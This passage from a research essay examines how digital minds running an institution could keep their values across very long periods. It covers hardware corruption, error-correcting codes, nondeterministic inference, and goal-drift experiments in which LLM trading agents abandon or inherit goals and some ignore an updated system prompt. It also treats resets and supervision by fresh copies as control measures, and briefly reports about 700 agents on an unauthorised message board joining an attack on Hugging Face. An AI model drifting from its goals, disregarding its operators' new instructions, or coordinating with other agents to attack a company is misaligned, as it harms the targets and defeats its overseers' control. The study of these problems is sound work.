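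*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that defective chips missed by factory tests turn up in data centres at least ten times as often as published industry targets allow. It also says that data-centre software often assumes faulty hardware will stop at once. *Unix Tools* cites an analysis by Meta in which silent corruption affected about one machine in a thousand, and adds that such an event can be expected every one to two weeks in large AI training runs.

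*Unix Tools* also summarises two older storage studies. In 2007, the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 computers over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, a little over one byte in a billion. In a 2008 study of 1.53 million disk drives, the storage company NetApp found over 400,000 blocks of data that no longer matched their checksums (short numbers computed from the data to detect errors). Cheaper drives corrupted data ten times as often as expensive ones.

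*Unix Tools* gives an error rate for CERN of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per bit, which is 80 times the rate in Finnveden's example. If each bit of the petabyte had that chance of going wrong between daily corrections, five copies would leave about 50 wrong bits after a billion years, but seven copies would reduce the chance of even one wrong bit to about one in five million. Two more copies are therefore enough to handle a much higher error rate, as long as the errors are independent.

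Field data suggest that errors do not fall at random across machines. CERN's tests of 3,000 computers detected 500 errors on only 100 of them. If the errors had been random, about 460 computers would have had at least one. A few bad machines seem to have produced most of the errors.

Faults within a single chip also have a pattern. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre processor, using more than three million hours of simulator time. When a defect flipped bits, it flipped just one bit in fewer than 40% of cases. The corrupted values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, so a single defect could corrupt three of five copies of a bit stored at regular intervals on one chip. Only about 1% of the silent errors produced infinity or an invalid number, which a program could easily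 detect. Because the defects were simulated, the results do not show how often each pattern occurs in service.

These findings are a reason to put the copies on different machines. Running a calculation three times on the same bad chip may produce the same wrong answer each time. If one machine in a thousand is faulty and an operator picks five at random, the chance that three or more are faulty is about one in a hundred million. But the operator would have to avoid buying all five from one production batch, because they could share a defect.

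### Cryptographic hashes

Voting requires several copies, but someone with only one can check it against a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculated from the original file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one letter of a constitution would change about half of them. The chance that random damage leaves the fingerprint the same is about one in 10⁷⁷.

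Keepers who have a reliable hash of the original file need only one intact copy to restore it. If four of five copies have gone bad, a vote among them may fail, but the keepers can hash each copy and replace the bad ones with the one that matches the recorded hash. The hash only detects damage, so it can't help rebuild the file if every copy is bad.

The keepers also need a reference fingerprint they can trust, because an official who can replace both the stored mind and its fingerprint can make any substitute look genuine. The founders might therefore lodge the fingerprint with many parties who distrust one another, publish it widely or engrave it in stone, which is practical because it is so short. The keepers would also have to replace the fingerprinting method from time to time. MD5 and SHA-1 were once standard methods, but researchers have since learned to produce pairs of different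 files with the same fingerprint. A dishonest engineer could prepare such a pair, submit one file for approval and swap in the other later. For an archive meant to last a million years, the keepers would need to calculate new fingerprints with a stronger method while the old ones were still trustworthy.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone calculated the hash. If a faulty chip corrupted the file before then, the corrupted version will pass every later check. Hash checks also cannot detect whether the founders misunderstood the mind they were storing. If they saved a judge who seemed fair in every test but was biased against foreigners, later checks would correctly show that the stored judge had not changed, bias included.

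### The cost of redundancy

After Finnveden gave his example, the reader who had asked for it objected that a civilisation using 24 of every 25 units of storage for redundancy might lose ground to rivals that accepted more errors. Even a power without rivals might prefer ten times as much usable storage with a small risk of drift.

Finnveden answered that protecting all data this well would be a heavy burden, but that only a few crucial files need so much protection, such as the minds of decision-makers. He added that resisting errors could be an advantage. Cancer usually harms the animal that has it, and random errors might likewise split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could conquer.

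He expected a power without rivals to be very rich. If its values needed only limited resources, it could easily spare enough for the protection. If it always wanted more, most of what it wanted would lie far away in space and time, so it would have a strong reason to avoid drift. He acknowledged that an institution less concerned with the distant future might decide not to spend resources on the protection.

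His answer about crucial files is convincing, and the storage is easier to provide than the example suggests. Twenty-five petabytes fit on about a thousand large hard disks already on sale. The example also uses plain repetition, which is far from the best method. A standard code adds 30 check bits to every 993 bits of data and can repair any three errors in the block. It takes 3% more storage than the data alone, compared with 400% more for five copies. If errors occurred at Finnveden's rate and were corrected daily, the chance of losing anything in the petabyte over a billion years would be less than one in a hundred million.

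With a better code, the keepers could also divide the file among ten sites so that any five could rebuild it. This doubles the storage, and the file is lost only if six sites fail on the same day, which has a probability of about 0.008% over a billion years. Together, the two codes need about twice the original storage instead of 25 times. Like the original example, these figures assume independent failures, so the keepers would have to spread each block over many chips in case a defect damages several neighbouring bits.

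Protecting minds while they run takes more resources than protecting stored ones, because each extra copy uses processors and energy as well as storage. A government that ran every calculation in its economy three times would get a third as much work from its machines as a rival that ran each one once. Finnveden and colleagues note that almost nobody does this today, except in especially important applications, because ordinary hardware is reliable enough. An institution could likewise repeat calculations only where a hidden error would spread, such as when making the file from which it will start all its future judges.

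## How identical copies can come to act on different values

According to premise 2, minds that run from a stored copy keep its values, or their keepers can notice and undo a change. Redundant storage and hashes can show that a file has not changed, but an institution's founders care about what its minds aim for, and a mind's aims can change while its file stays the same.

### Four kinds of sameness

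Two judges have the same *file* if their files match bit for bit. They perform the same *computation* if, given the same inputs, they always go through the same steps and reach the same result. They show the same *behaviour* if they do the same things over some period. They have the same *values* if they would pursue the same goals by the same standards in any situation, including situations that never arise.

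Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Suppose the judge in the capital and the judge in the port run from the same file, but on different makes of chip that round numbers differently. Given the same closely balanced appeal, one allows it and the other dismisses it, because their computations differ even though their files are the same. If engineers remove the discrepancy by installing identical chips, the judges still behave differently because one hears tax cases and the other hears smuggling cases, a harmless difference that the founders intended.

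Minds with different values can also behave the same way. Two judges may give the same rulings for ten years, one out of respect for the law and the other because inspectors read every ruling. Nobody could tell them apart until the inspectors stopped reading.

Two judges with different files may also have the same values, as two people can. Comparing files can therefore wrongly suggest either that judges' values match or that they differ, but it is by far the easiest test to carry out.

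### Goals that refer to oneself

Suppose technicians scan the brain of a woman who wants above all to go on living, and start two copies of her in identical rooms. They tell each copy that the computer will have space for only one of them after midnight. Both copies say "Keep me." Their files, computations and behaviour are identical, but each wants an outcome that the other is trying to prevent.

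The conflict comes from the word "me", which refers to a different copy in each room. If the copies are A and B, A assigns a value of 1 to futures in which A survives and 0 to the rest, while B does the same for futures in which B survives. When only one can survive, any future that satisfies one copy's goal prevents the other's from being satisfied. If the woman had wanted at least one copy of herself to survive, both copies would have assigned the same value to each future and had no reason to fight.

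Philosophers call goals of the first kind agent-relative. Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons for caution about staffing an institution with human brain emulations. The emulations might have such goals, with each copy pursuing its own happiness, and human values drift more than they need to. They suggest that engineers might modify the emulations to serve the main goal more wholeheartedly, or that strong institutional control might compensate. But they expect newly designed AI systems to arrive sooner than emulations and to give their makers more control over goals.

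The makers of a new system could try to state its goal without any word like "me". For example, the goal could be that someone upholds the constitution, rather than that the system itself does. But such words are easy to overlook. If the founders tell their judge to protect "this court", copies in the capital and the port may fight over which has jurisdiction over a ship seized between the two. "Now" and "the present government" cause similar trouble between copies that start work in different years. Error correction does not prevent these conflicts, because it preserves the self-referring goal exactly.

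### Rounding errors and busy servers

In current AI systems, the same file can produce different computations. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next *token*, a word or part of a word, usually partly at random. Operators can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable token. The same request should then get the same answer every time.

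In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* begins its explanation with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. The lab added eight numbers that sum to zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

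Identical copies can give different answers to the same input because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and can change the result. A digital mind serving as a judge could therefore rule differently depending on how many other people were using the machine. Another common explanation is that chips do many calculations at once and add the results in whatever order they finish. The lab rejects this as the cause, since the same large multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

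Engineers can fix this, but the fix slows the model down. *The Unseen Variable* reports that the lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers then matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) puts the slowdown at 61.5% for the lab's version and at 34.35% on average for LMSYS's own. LMSYS's software also lets operators reuse the same starting point for the random choices, so even a model that chooses at random can repeat itself exactly.

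Even then, the lab warns, a different chip or software version may give a different result. An institution that lasted a million years would replace its chips many times, and its engineers would have to make every new generation add and round exactly as the first did. This is possible because one digital computer can simulate another, but simulation would probably waste much of the new chips' speed.

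Until engineers fix the problem, it also weakens the majority votes that protect a running mind from faulty hardware. Five healthy machines could return five different texts, so simply comparing texts would not show whether a machine was faulty. The keepers could compare verdicts instead of wording, but then someone would have to judge whether two differently worded verdicts mean the same thing.

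Different wording is weak evidence of different values, because a judge with settled values would presumably reach the same verdict in most cases, whichever of 80 phrasings it used. Rounding matters more when a case is almost evenly balanced, because a tiny difference can then decide the verdict. Suppose rounding makes two copies disagree in one case in 10,000, and both hear the same 10,000 cases each year. After a year, they would probably have disagreed about at least one case, and from then on they would have different precedents to follow.

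### Learning with an unchanged file

Even if engineers make every computation repeatable, two copies serving as judges will still hear different cases and remember them. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change human goals: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. They think developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could reduce or remove these influences. But an agent that has to act in the world must keep learning facts and updating its rules of thumb, and they doubt that anyone could be confident this would never shift its values.

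Current language models are a good test case because their files do not change as they work. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen after training. The *context* does change. It is the text that the model takes into account when it chooses each new token, including its instructions, its own earlier output and any messages it receives. If an agent that runs on such a model gradually abandons its goal, the cause is the context or random choices of tokens, because its file has not changed.

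Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether context alone could make an agent depart from its goal. They put four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) in charge of a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. The available stocks forced it to choose between the two. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful rivals, but none of these ordered it to change its goal. Once it departed from that goal, it also received articles praising its new strategy.

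The researchers compared each agent with the same model under no pressure. If the unpressured agent put a share φ_b of its available money into stocks that served its goal, and the pressured one put in φ_e, then

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or zero if φ_e is the larger.

An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 runs with different selections of messages.

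All four models drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, scored above 0.9 on the profit goal, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A more emphatic prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only" and told it to ignore the other goal, almost eliminated the drift.

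These scores may not measure changes in values. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to qualities the developers had trained into the models. For example, an email explaining how the fund could help pensioners influenced the agents more than a blunt demand did. An agent that cares about being helpful may read a short instruction to cut emissions as leaving room for exceptions, and a fresh copy might decide the same way if it read the same emails. In that case, the stored values would not have changed, and the score would only reflect a conflict between them and the instruction.

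A second experiment comes closer to value drift. The agent's goal was to reduce emissions, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch back. Arike and colleagues tested whether the agent would come to treat profit as a goal in itself, and gave every agent the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, its drift score for investing new money never rose above zero, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell its old holdings.

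All four models were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones. An institution could have the same trouble with a judge who decides new cases correctly but never reopens earlier bad rulings.

To find out why agents failed to switch back, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with one token repeated thousands of times. The agents then usually drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that the agents were imitating the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

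### Drift inherited from another agent

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with GPT-4o mini and several later models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last two were tested with and without thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Each test used ten random seeds. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except GPT-4o mini kept to the profit goal for all 30 quarters.

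The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal. Each received the original system prompt and the full record of GPT-4o mini's 30 quarters, and managed the fund for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude generally identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to it. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters before it was due to switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

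An institution that lasts for centuries would constantly have to hand over work. A new copy of a digital judge, for example, would need the case files, which contain the previous judge's reasoning. If the previous judge had drifted from its original values, the new copy might follow those precedents instead of the constitution. Resetting the judge to the stored original would not help much if it then read the same files.

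Another test used each model's own record. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The thinking version of Claude usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. An agent that ignores a new instruction would be a problem for founders who want voters to be able to amend the constitution, even though its steadfastness may look admirable.

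These results depend on the task. Menon and colleagues also told agents to sort emergency room patients by putting the insured ahead of the uninsured, while pressuring them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift after a period of pressure. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund. They ran only five seeds per test in the emergency room task, and the agents in both settings chose between just two goals.

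An agent can also forget its goal if the software around it shortens the context. Language models can take in only so much text at once, so this software may summarise or discard earlier material during a long task. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, note that doing this aggressively puts correctness at some risk. If the summary omits a standing instruction, that instruction no longer influences the agent unless something restores it. The stored original would still be intact and match its hash.

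Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, ran a related test with an agent that played a puzzle game while a separate program kept a record of its commitments. The agent's score for abandoning its plan was 0 with the record and 1, the maximum, without it. This is weaker evidence of forgetting than it sounds, because in the runs without the record, the agent never saw the plan it was scored against. The program still worked out the plan that the full system would have followed, so the score mainly shows that the agent did not come up with the same plan by itself. Arjmandi used three runs per condition on one game, could not calculate the score for one of the runs without the record, and reports that no version of the agent completed a level.

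Agents that run at the same time can also influence one another. According to Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared an unauthorised message board joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. This would show identical copies diverging only if all the agents ran the same model.

### From short tests to centuries

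A test that lasts hours can show that an agent drifts, but it can hardly show that the agent would stay loyal for a century. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs. If its true chance of failing this way were 1.25% per run, it would still complete 240 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would have an even chance of failing at least once in the next 55 runs.

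Suppose that one run is a day of a judge's work, and that founders want a 99% chance of no failure in a million years. The failure rate would have to be below about 3 in 100 billion per day. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 110 billion runs without a failure. This is less impractical for digital minds than for people, because a million copies could share the work and do 110,000 runs each.

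But parallel testing measures many short careers, and the founders need to know about long ones. In the trading tests, drift increased with the length of the agent's history. A judge who is reliable on a billion first days may still be unreliable in the fiftieth year. A short test also cannot show whether drift continues indefinitely or settles at an attractor, as customs sometimes do. Resetting the judge often would keep every career short and make the tests more relevant, but it would also erase what the judge has learned.

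The trading simulation covered up to 74 quarters, or more than 18 years of a fund's life, but no new technology or political movement appeared in that time, and the agent never had to revise its idea of what an emission was. A run of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a short novel, which a busy judge might read in a week. The tests also used models with frozen weights, so they provide no evidence about minds that rewrite themselves as they learn.

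Arike and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They advise against using their test on later models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they did not examine goals that models acquire in training. The newer models' resistance to direct pressure suggests that developers can fix particular kinds of drift fairly quickly, but inherited drift shows that fixing one kind can leave others in place.

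### When the concepts change

Some discoveries leave an agent unsure what its goal refers to. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Its goal is intact but refers to things that its new picture of the world may not contain. De Blanc calls an agent's picture of the world its *ontology*, and a failure of this kind an *ontological crisis*.

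In his much smaller worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have values of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places, so it needs values for all five.

De Blanc translates the goal by matching each new place to the old ones. If φ(i, j) is the probability that new place j corresponds to old place i, then the value of new place j is

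U_new(j) = φ(1, j)U_old(1) + φ(2, j)U_old(2) + φ(3, j)U_old(3) + φ(4, j)U_old(4).

A computer program finds the probabilities by searching for the match that lets each picture of the corridor predict the other as accurately as possible, both in what the agent will see and where its moves will take it. The table shows the best match from ten attempts. De Blanc considers only the goal of standing at the right end, but the same match can also translate the goal of standing at the third place from the left.

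| New place | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end survives the translation intact, as most people would expect. The other goal changes because it referred to a place that was both third from the left and second from the right in the old corridor, so nobody had to say which position mattered. These are different places in the new corridor, and the translation makes a compromise that no programmer chose, giving full value to the second from the right and about half value to the third from the left.

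Laws have the same kind of gap. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and two hundred years later some citizens run thousands of copies of themselves. The founders never had to decide whether "person" meant a living body or a stream of experience, because the two always went together. Even a judge who remembered the founders' intentions perfectly may find nothing in them that settles how many votes the copies get.

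Identical copies may also resolve such a crisis differently. De Blanc's program started each search from a random point and found several solutions, each better than any similar one. Two judges who searched separately could settle on different translations and so have different goals, even though they came from the same file and learned the same fact. They could avoid this by starting their searches from the same point or by agreeing on one translation, but agreement would not show that the founders wanted that translation.

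De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models of the world. He suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible ontologies and have the goal translated into each one before switching the agent on. This works only for discoveries that the family covers. Another option is to define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, not a signal that an agent might learn to manipulate. Such a definition would also bring back self-referring goals, since each copy would want a good signal on its own sensors.

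### Whether values can sit in a separate file

Many of these problems would be easier if engineers could keep an agent's values separate from the rest of its mind, for example as a mathematical function that scores possible futures. The agent could then learn without altering the function. Finnveden has said that this would make an agent's goals easy to preserve, because engineers would only have to store the function with enough redundancy. Most of his paper's discussion of supervision and resetting would then be unnecessary. But while writing it, he mostly imagined agents whose values were not separate from the rest of their minds. Humans are the only example of general intelligence that he and his co-authors had to go on, and human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking.

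Heylighen argues that values have to be spread out in this way. He defines values as systematic preferences and gives the example of a shopper, who may care about price, safety, looks, durability, the seller and much else, but cannot list all these criteria or say exactly how much weight each deserves. He attributes this to evolution, which produced many partial tests of what is good for an organism, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. These tests act on different parts of a problem and over different time spans, and nothing adds them up into a single score.

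Heylighen also argues that an agent needs its values to think. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, and real life has no fixed list of moves. An agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and it uses its values to decide what is worth noticing. He concludes that knowledge and values are inseparable in practice. He sees the same mixture in language models, which generate each next word from patterns that combine what human writers believed with what they approved of.

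His argument shows that no agent could score every possible future, but it does not rule out a goal kept separate from what the agent learns. A chess program's definition of checkmate takes up a few lines, which stay the same however much the program learns about strategy. The program learns to recognise promising positions on the way to checkmate. If it learned badly, it would play for the wrong positions even though its definition of winning had not changed. Keeping the goal separate protects the goal, but not the judgements the agent relies on to pursue it.

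In the trading experiments, the agents' goal was a separate piece of text that stayed unchanged at the start of the context, yet the agents still drifted away from it. When Menon and colleagues rewrote that text, two of the models kept behaving as before. However, a model has to interpret a system prompt, and a function that directly controlled an agent's choices might work much better. Nobody has yet built such a function for a goal as complicated as preserving democracy.

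Values are no harder to store when they are spread through the whole mind, because a copy of all a language model's weights contains whatever values the weights hold, even if no one can find them there. They are harder to preserve when the mind learns, because any change to its knowledge may also change its values. A separate values file would avoid that problem but would be more vulnerable to ontological crises, because a formula offers no alternative standard when one of its terms loses its meaning. A mind with many overlapping standards might cope better, just as people kept caring about their houses after learning that solid objects are mostly empty space.

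Founders who managed to write their values in a separate file would still need to store a mind that understood what the words meant.

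## Checking running minds against a stored original

Finnveden and colleagues propose giving as little power as possible to minds that have worked and learned for a long time, and as much as possible to copies that have barely changed. They do not rely on each mind to stay loyal, because a mind that learns can change even while its files stay intact.

### Resets, reviewers and fresh judges

The simplest measure is to reset each mind often to a state that its keepers have tested thoroughly. Suppose a judge has a one in 10,000 chance of drifting on any given day. Without resets, about two thirds of the judges will have drifted after thirty years. If the keepers restore the stored original every month, about 0.15% of judges will be in a drifted state at any time, and none for longer than a month. Resets help even more if the risk grows with experience, as it did in the trading experiments.

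However, a judge following a tax fraud through ten years of accounts cannot start again every month. A fresh copy could read its predecessor's notes, but it might pick up the predecessor's drift from them.

For long tasks, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having less-exposed copies supervise the experienced ones. For example, a supervisor could check a judge's rulings without reading everything the judge has read. It may not be able to tell whether each ruling is the best one, but it can block a catastrophic one, such as an order to dissolve parliament. Tools that let the supervisor read the judge's thoughts would make this much easier. A supervisor who knows little is less likely to drift but easier to deceive. For engineers and scientists, Finnveden and colleagues suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted mind that gives it a new skill, and then testing the changed mind.

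When a case is new or the stakes are high, the keepers can run a fresh copy of the stored original, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a verdict. The other minds can then have an imperfect grasp of the founders' values, as long as they know roughly what this judge would say, want to act on it, and ask when in doubt. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that an institution with a complex goal would prefer this arrangement. Inspectors can check a tax official's predictions of the judge's verdicts by asking the judge. Having a single source of rulings also stops each ministry from developing its own version of the constitution. But the whole institution would follow a faulty judge, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several judges who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

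The fresh judge knows only what others tell it, so whoever writes the summary of the case strongly influences the verdict. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all could then discuss the case. They also propose a majority vote among minds with slightly different backgrounds, to remove drift that is effectively random.

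### What a vote among copies is worth

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of equally reliable voters who choose between two answers. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

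Suppose each copy of the judge is wrong in 10% of cases and the errors are independent. A panel of nine copies reaches the wrong verdict only when at least five are wrong, which happens in about one case in 1,100.

Now suppose half of each copy's errors come from a blind spot in the stored file. In one case in twenty, an argument fools every copy. In the other cases, each copy has an independent 5.3% chance of being wrong. A single copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but the panel of nine is wrong 5% of the time, and adding more copies barely helps.

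| Copies voting | Wrong verdicts if errors are independent | Wrong verdicts with the blind spot | Independent votes they are worth with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 1.9 |
| 25 | 0.00002% | 5.0% | 2.0 |

The last column uses a formula from *Odds Law* (2026), which compares how widely the votes scatter with how widely independent votes would. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, then n voters are worth

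n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With the blind spot, ρ is about 0.47, so even a million copies would be worth only 2.1 independent votes. *Odds Law* also proves that correlation merely slows the improvement if no situation makes most voters wrong together. If some situations do, the group gets those wrong however large it is.

Giving the copies different briefings can help if the misleading argument appears in only some of them. If four of the nine copies encounter it, the panel gets the case wrong only when at least one of the other five also makes a mistake. The panel's error rate then falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But if five encounter it, the panel always gets the case wrong, and the keepers do not know in advance which argument to keep rare. Different briefings help even less against a bias that needs no special argument to trigger it, such as a prejudice against foreigners.

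Current AI models share many errors even when different companies made them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. The majority would have been right on about 94% if the errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, though a panel of judges would face disputed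 cases too.

Copies of one model do worse than a mixed panel. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors in rough numerical estimates correlate. The correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. By the formula above, any number of answers from one model would be worth at most 1.1 independent estimates, compared with 1.7 for answers from different models.

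Mixing models may become less useful as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an attempt to make copies of a model less alike by giving them different instructions. Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b voted on the answers to 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. With identical instructions, they solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. With three different mixtures of instructions such as "try small cases first" or "work backwards", they solved 40, 40 and 38. Each mixture had only one run, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

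Nitarach's estimates of correlation were all negative, but this does not establish his claim that there was none left to remove. His method excludes problems that every copy got right or every copy got wrong, where shared errors would be most visible. For the remaining problems, his formula always gives −1/(n − 1) for n attempts, or −0.143 for eight, however many copies were right.

He also reports that at least one of twenty attempts was right on about 45 problems, while the best vote solved 42. Copies that examined one another's reasoning might therefore do better than copies that only voted, which supports Finnveden and colleagues' suggestion that the copies discuss each case. But checking often exposes a wrong mathematical answer, and judges who disagree about values may have nothing to check against except their own opinions.

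### Telling drift from learning

Deciding which changes to undo is harder. The keepers can test for each of Finnveden and colleagues' three signs of drift. Anyone can check whether the new view contradicts a clear statement of the old values. To see whether the original would reject a faithful summary of the new view, the keepers can start a less-informed copy and let it question the experienced one, or have limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that the original would reject. To see whether the order of the arguments affects the verdict, they can give several copies the same material in different orders.

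Suppose a constitution says owners may treat their animals as they please, and the stored original believes lobsters feel nothing. Forty years later, after reading a lot of research on pain, the running judges fine a restaurant for boiling lobsters alive. Suppose also that they are right, and that their ruling is a moral improvement the original had not yet understood.

The fine for boiling lobsters contradicts the constitution, which is a sign of drift. The original may also reject the fine after hearing in one paragraph that judges now punish cooks for this, but accept it after reading 200 pages about the animals' nerves and behaviour. Both summaries could be accurate. Finnveden and colleagues concede that a good decision can easily sound terrible if a summary omits something crucial. They say the keepers would need either a strict definition of "faithful" or a very high bar before the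 original could declare that its successor had drifted. If ten fresh copies each read the research in a different order and all support the fine, there is no sign that the order of the arguments caused drift.

A change for the worse could give the same results. For example, the constitution might promise equal treatment, but a flawed body of research might persuade the judges that poor people suffer less in prison, so they begin to give poor defendants longer sentences. This would contradict the constitution, the original would object on reading a short summary, and ten copies that read the research in different orders would all agree with the judges. The signs can show that a view has moved away from the original's, but not whether it has improved.

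The definition of drift does not settle the matter either, because whether the earlier version would have endorsed a change depends on whether it has studied the evidence. The original rejects the fine at first and may approve it after studying the evidence, but by then it is no longer the unchanged mind whose approval was supposed to count. The founders have to decide how much study to allow. If they allow little, the original will block moral improvements that take long to explain, but allowing more gives a clever advocate more time to mislead it.

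It might help to ask which of the founders' values was more basic. If they permitted any treatment of animals only because they thought animals could not suffer, the judges have applied an old value to a new fact. But if they cared about owners' rights regardless of what animals felt, the judges have replaced their value. The founders may never have considered this question, in which case the original cannot settle it. The founders could instead specify a procedure in advance. For example, a new reading could take effect if nine tenths of the fresh copies accept it after a year of study and the voters then approve it. The institution would then preserve the procedure, though its verdicts on lobsters could change.

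### Refusing to hear the argument

If reviewers keep objecting to experienced minds, or fresh copies keep disagreeing, the institution can stop considering the question. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution worried enough about drift could choose an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. It could then build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the judges. In the lobster case, these filters would hide all research on pain in shellfish. They would also have to recognise the argument when it was reworded, and a filter that could interpret the argument well enough to do this might itself need checking for drift.

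This would keep the judges loyal, but lobsters would be boiled alive for as long as the institution lasted. The institution also could not tell what else it was losing, because some mind would have to consider a forbidden argument to find out whether it was sound. Halting all philosophy would extend this problem to every question the founders had not settled.

Such a ban may also be the only way to preserve some values. Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions that pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving in similar ways, for example because moral questions have objective answers. In that case, people could stabilise many different sets of values only in institutions that refused to investigate certain questions.

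Halting technological development as well would avoid most new dilemmas, but it could trap the institution on Earth, where complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years. An institution that cannot hold back its rivals could not safely stagnate, and will probably have to replace its minds with more capable ones.

### How values pass to a successor system

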